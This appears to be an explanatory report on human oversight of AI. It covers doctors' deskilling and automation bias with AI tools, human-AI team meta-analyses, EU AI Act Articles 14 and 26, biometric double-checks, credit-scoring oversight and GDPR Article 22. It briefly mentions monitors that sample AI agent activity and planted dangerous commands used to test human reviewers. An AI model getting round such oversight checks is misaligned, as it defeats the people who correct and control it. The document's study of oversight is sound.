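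When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided performance might fall during regular AI use and recover afterwards. If so, the Norwegian result provides little reassurance for a hospital whose doctors use AI regularly and must work without it during a breakdown. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

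Other studies are more encouraging but have weaknesses. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found no decline in unaided detection, but doctors may improve with practice over such a long period. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that the loss of skill still had no established solution.

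### Faulty advice from language models

A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis gets a fluent argument rather than a mark on an image, and checking that argument may take as much thought as reaching a diagnosis alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with serious mistakes in three of the cases.

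Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors who received faulty advice reasoned significantly less well, even though they had taken the course. The trial had no untrained group and no group without access to AI, so it cannot show whether the course helped or whether a model that is wrong half the time is worse than no model.

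A later trial tested a remedy with 72 doctors trained in using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which were again seriously wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured warning light for each case, based on the average confidence rating of three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them. The light draws attention to the cases most likely to need it, which is more useful than a general reminder to be careful, but it could give false reassurance if all three models made the same mistake.

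Sánchez describes an experiment that presented the same wrong advice to doctors as coming either from AI or from a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Asking a senior colleague to confirm the AI's answer may therefore do little good if the colleague has seen that answer too.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

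The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
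| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time with the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% of the time with the reviews. The participants achieved most of that potential with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

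Combinations of people and AI showed performance losses in decisions between fixed options, but not in creative work such as writing. The decisions are more like oversight, since in over 95% of the combinations studied a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer.

Open-ended diagnosis fits the pattern. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, both below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone. A high score on written test cases does not show that the model could safely treat patients alone.

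The problem persists with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on 26 October, covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most studies had not tested AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so individual figures may be wrong. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, mostly manual analysis.

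In the update, results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In the update, explanations from the AI were also associated with greater improvement over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the papers behind the 2024 analysis and offers a possible reason. Combinations with explanations beat both people alone and AI alone only where people also learned whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, an explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so they don't establish causes and still need to be tested.

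### Fitting the doctor into the system

A hospital can protect a doctor's judgement by having her form it before she sees the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if both had cleared it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, but it kept both readers, so it did not reduce their workload as MASAI did. A programme could instead have a single radiologist record her opinion before the AI's marks appear. This is harder in colonoscopy, because the doctor has to notice a polyp while the camera is passing it.

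*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which doctors did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This supports having doctors form their own assessment to compare with the AI's, but it does not show whether they should do so before or after seeing the AI's output.

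Hospitals also have to decide which cases get the most human attention. MASAI gave two readers to the mammograms with the highest AI scores, where cancer was most likely. This approach is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram. A programme could send a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist who does not know the score, much as OpenAI rechecks a sample of agent activity that its first monitors have cleared. If a programme screened 100,000 women a year and 88% of the mammograms had a single reader, rechecking 5% of those would add 4,400 readings to about 112,000, an increase of about 4%. If the second reader found one further cancer in every 1,000 rechecked mammograms, the programme would find only four or five a year this way, so several programmes would need to pool their results.

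The Polish study gives reason to doubt that regular work without AI is enough to maintain doctors' skill. Its doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill or attention, doctors may also need feedback on what they missed. Beginners need particular care, since Norwegian beginners gained most from AI while using it but had no statistically clear gain once they stopped using it.

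Detecting a loss of skill in an individual doctor is difficult. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. Hospitals can monitor groups of doctors this way, but for individuals they need a quicker test, such as a set of recorded examinations with known findings.

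Such a set can also test how well a doctor oversees the AI, if it includes cases where the AI is wrong. It should include both false alarms and misses, because a doctor may be good at catching one and poor at the other. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight because, if the AI is right 98% of the time, a doctor who always agrees with it also scores 98% and catches none of its errors. Anthropic used the same approach when it slipped dangerous commands into testers' permission prompts. But a test needs far more errors than ordinary work contains, and people who expect errors may be more alert than usual. Mixing unannounced cases into routine work would give a more realistic result.

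Even a careful doctor can't detect some of an AI system's failures, because she sees one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor at the bedside could dismiss a false alert, but finding out how often the model missed sepsis required the records of thousands of patients.

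## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

Hospitals and software companies can largely choose how closely people supervise their AI, but the European Union's AI Act will limit that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission can already enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, share the duty of oversight.

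### What the provider must make possible

The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. More autonomous or riskier systems need stronger measures.

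The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. She must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly, and be able to interpret its output. A loan officer, for example, would struggle to interpret a credit score of 580 without knowing what share of people with that score fail to repay.

The person overseeing the system must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. A stop button works only if there is time to press it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, which alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

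The clause on automation bias requires less. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but people can know about a bias and still have it. In the Pakistani trial, faulty advice misled even doctors who had AI training.

Article 14 provides for two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, power and knowledge. It deals with the third, self-control, mainly through the clause on automation bias, and it does not mention the fourth, the overseer's motives.

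### Two people for biometric matches

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that compares people in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

A second check helps, but how much depends on the system's accuracy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that Detroit's police chief admitted his force's face recognition was wrong 96% of the time. If such a system produced 100 matches, and each checker confirmed all four correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, one checker would let about 19 false matches through. Two checkers working independently would let about four through, so about half of the confirmed matches would still be wrong.

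EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the protection where people need it most.

### What the deployer must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

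The requirement of authority matters because an override button is of little use to an employee whose manager objects whenever she presses it. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. An inspector could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but this is not explicit in the text.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to relax a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change does not extend to overseers of high-risk systems. The amended Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires them to be competent and trained.

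### New dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, the new date covers recruitment and creditworthiness systems, while AI in products such as medical devices and vehicles has until 2 August 2028.

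The EU's main reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, each provider has to show for itself that people can oversee its system "effectively". Cobalt reported that the standards, the arrangements for assessing conformity and the Commission's guidelines were still in development. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline*, but following it does not create the same presumption.

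Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. These systems generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could use it for years without these duties.

### A bank's credit-scoring system

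Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants and recommends whether to lend, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The Act does not prescribe specific measures for this case, but the bank and its supplier could reasonably divide the work as follows.

| The officer must be able to | The provider supplies | The bank arranges |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Error rates for different groups, and a list of cases it handles badly, such as applicants who recently moved to the country | Training on real files |
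| Stay alert to automation bias | A setting that hides the score until the officer has recorded a first opinion | Use of that setting, and enough time per file |
| Interpret the score | The default rate for each score and the main factors behind it | Access to documents that confirm or contradict those factors |
| Override it | An override that takes no more effort than an acceptance | Written authority, and no targets that punish overrides |
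| Stop it | A way to suspend scoring without losing applications | A named person who can order a stop, and staff to assess applications by hand |

An inspector would probably start with the records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for reviewing decisions but not whether they do so. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission platform, suggests more useful evidence, such as records of what the reviewer saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and what other information was available.

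The bank must keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if their purpose requires it. Borrowers may take years to default, so six months of logs would not show whether officers had judged well. A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law is treated as meeting the general duty to monitor the system.

The rate at which officers override the system can mislead the inspector about the quality of their review. Suppose the system gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong. One team of officers overrides 500 recommendations at random, correcting about 25 errors and spoiling about 475 good recommendations. The bank then makes about 950 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations. A second team looks less independent because it overrides only 200 recommendations, but it is right in 150 of those cases, which leaves 400 wrong decisions.

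The time an officer has for each application is a better clue. An officer who decides 160 applications in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, which may not be enough to open the supporting documents.

The most direct check is to plant errors, such as a score based on a debt the file shows as repaid. If officers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 10% and 34%. The inspector could also give two groups of officers the same files with different scores. If their decisions change with the score regardless of what is in the documents, the review is mostly routine approval.

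Planted errors are particularly useful in lending because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its ordinary records can show which loans it should not have made, but they contain little information about good applicants it turned away.

### When the score is the decision

A bank already has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats the right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

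The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

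A German court saw that this would leave applicants without an explanation from anyone, because the agency did not make the lending decision and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders nearly always refuse applicants with poor scores. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the lender had drawn strongly on the score in the woman's case and whether an exception applied.

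After SCHUFA, a loan officer's signature is not enough to take an agency's score outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling concerned an outside agency, so it does not directly settle whether Article 22 covers scores that a bank calculates itself. Officers who agree with most scores may be deferring to the system, or they may be reviewing files carefully and finding that the system is accurate. Giving officers the same files with different scores would help show which explanation is right.

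The law may change again. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI amendment took effect.

UK data protection law counts a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so the definition depends on the quality of the review. The country's regulator had already said in 2020 that a decision does not escape the rules just because a person has rubber-stamped it. In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss someone. How well such a ban protects workers depends on how much a manager has to do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's alone.

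### Green's objection

Green doubts that people can do what such laws require of them. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven called for meaningful oversight. Those seven generally said that overseers should understand the algorithm, be free to override it and weigh other information too, which is close to what Article 14 requires.

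The research he reviews suggests that people are poor at all three. Explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Letting people override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

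Green also argues that oversight rules make poor systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because it found he would have received the same sentence without the score. But the score is useful only if judges are allowed to let it change a sentence, and in that case it needs to be reliable.

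The rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Green places more of the responsibility on the chief and the vendors, who had put an unreliable system into use.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant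 they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants with either AI also saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and they could ignore the recommendation. They therefore had much of the information and freedom that Article 14 requires.

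Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans. People who used it chose against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans.

The participants often did not follow the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

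The professionals rejected so much of the AI's advice that they lost the benefit of its accuracy, but they still followed it often enough to discriminate. They would presumably have discriminated more if they had always followed the generic AI, so their oversight probably reduced its bias without removing it. The experiment also described applicants by only six characteristics, so participants had little chance to use what they considered their main strength, judging a person's individual circumstances.

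The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which is the problem of motive that Article 14 does not address. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations provide such guidance, monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

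### Green's alternative and the replies

Green would require institutions to justify a system before anyone has to supervise it. A government agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since he thinks some uses, such as face recognition by police, should be banned however accurate they become. It would then consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could make decisions that follow fixed rules. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people would decide without it. In intermediate cases, the agency could combine human judgement with the algorithm only if research showed that the algorithm improved people's decisions.

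That research would start with experiments on members of the public and continue with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The AI Act does not rely on oversight alone. It bans some uses outright, and human oversight is one of several requirements for high-risk systems. This addresses part of Green's second objection, but Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Walter (2023) criticised the draft Act on similar grounds and argued that organisations should use human monitors only where such monitors have proved effective for the specific case.

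Oversight may also have value beyond accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An applicant who missed payments while she was ill may want to explain this to someone who can take it into account. Experiments that count correct predictions don't measure that benefit, and a loan officer needs more than three minutes per file to provide it.

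Some of the evidence on overrides is encouraging. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that forming their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's output can help people. These results support designing oversight carefully, though he doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem.

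His procedure would be hard to apply to a private bank, which has no electorate and may want to keep its lending methods secret. A financial supervisor could review the bank's case instead. The experiments would be easier to apply to a bank. The Parliament Magazine published its call for mandatory oversight tests while the Act was still a proposal, and the unfinished technical standards could still include them. A standard could require the provider of a credit-scoring system to plant errors in realistic files and report what share trained loan officers catch. The bank could repeat the test with its own staff and caseload.
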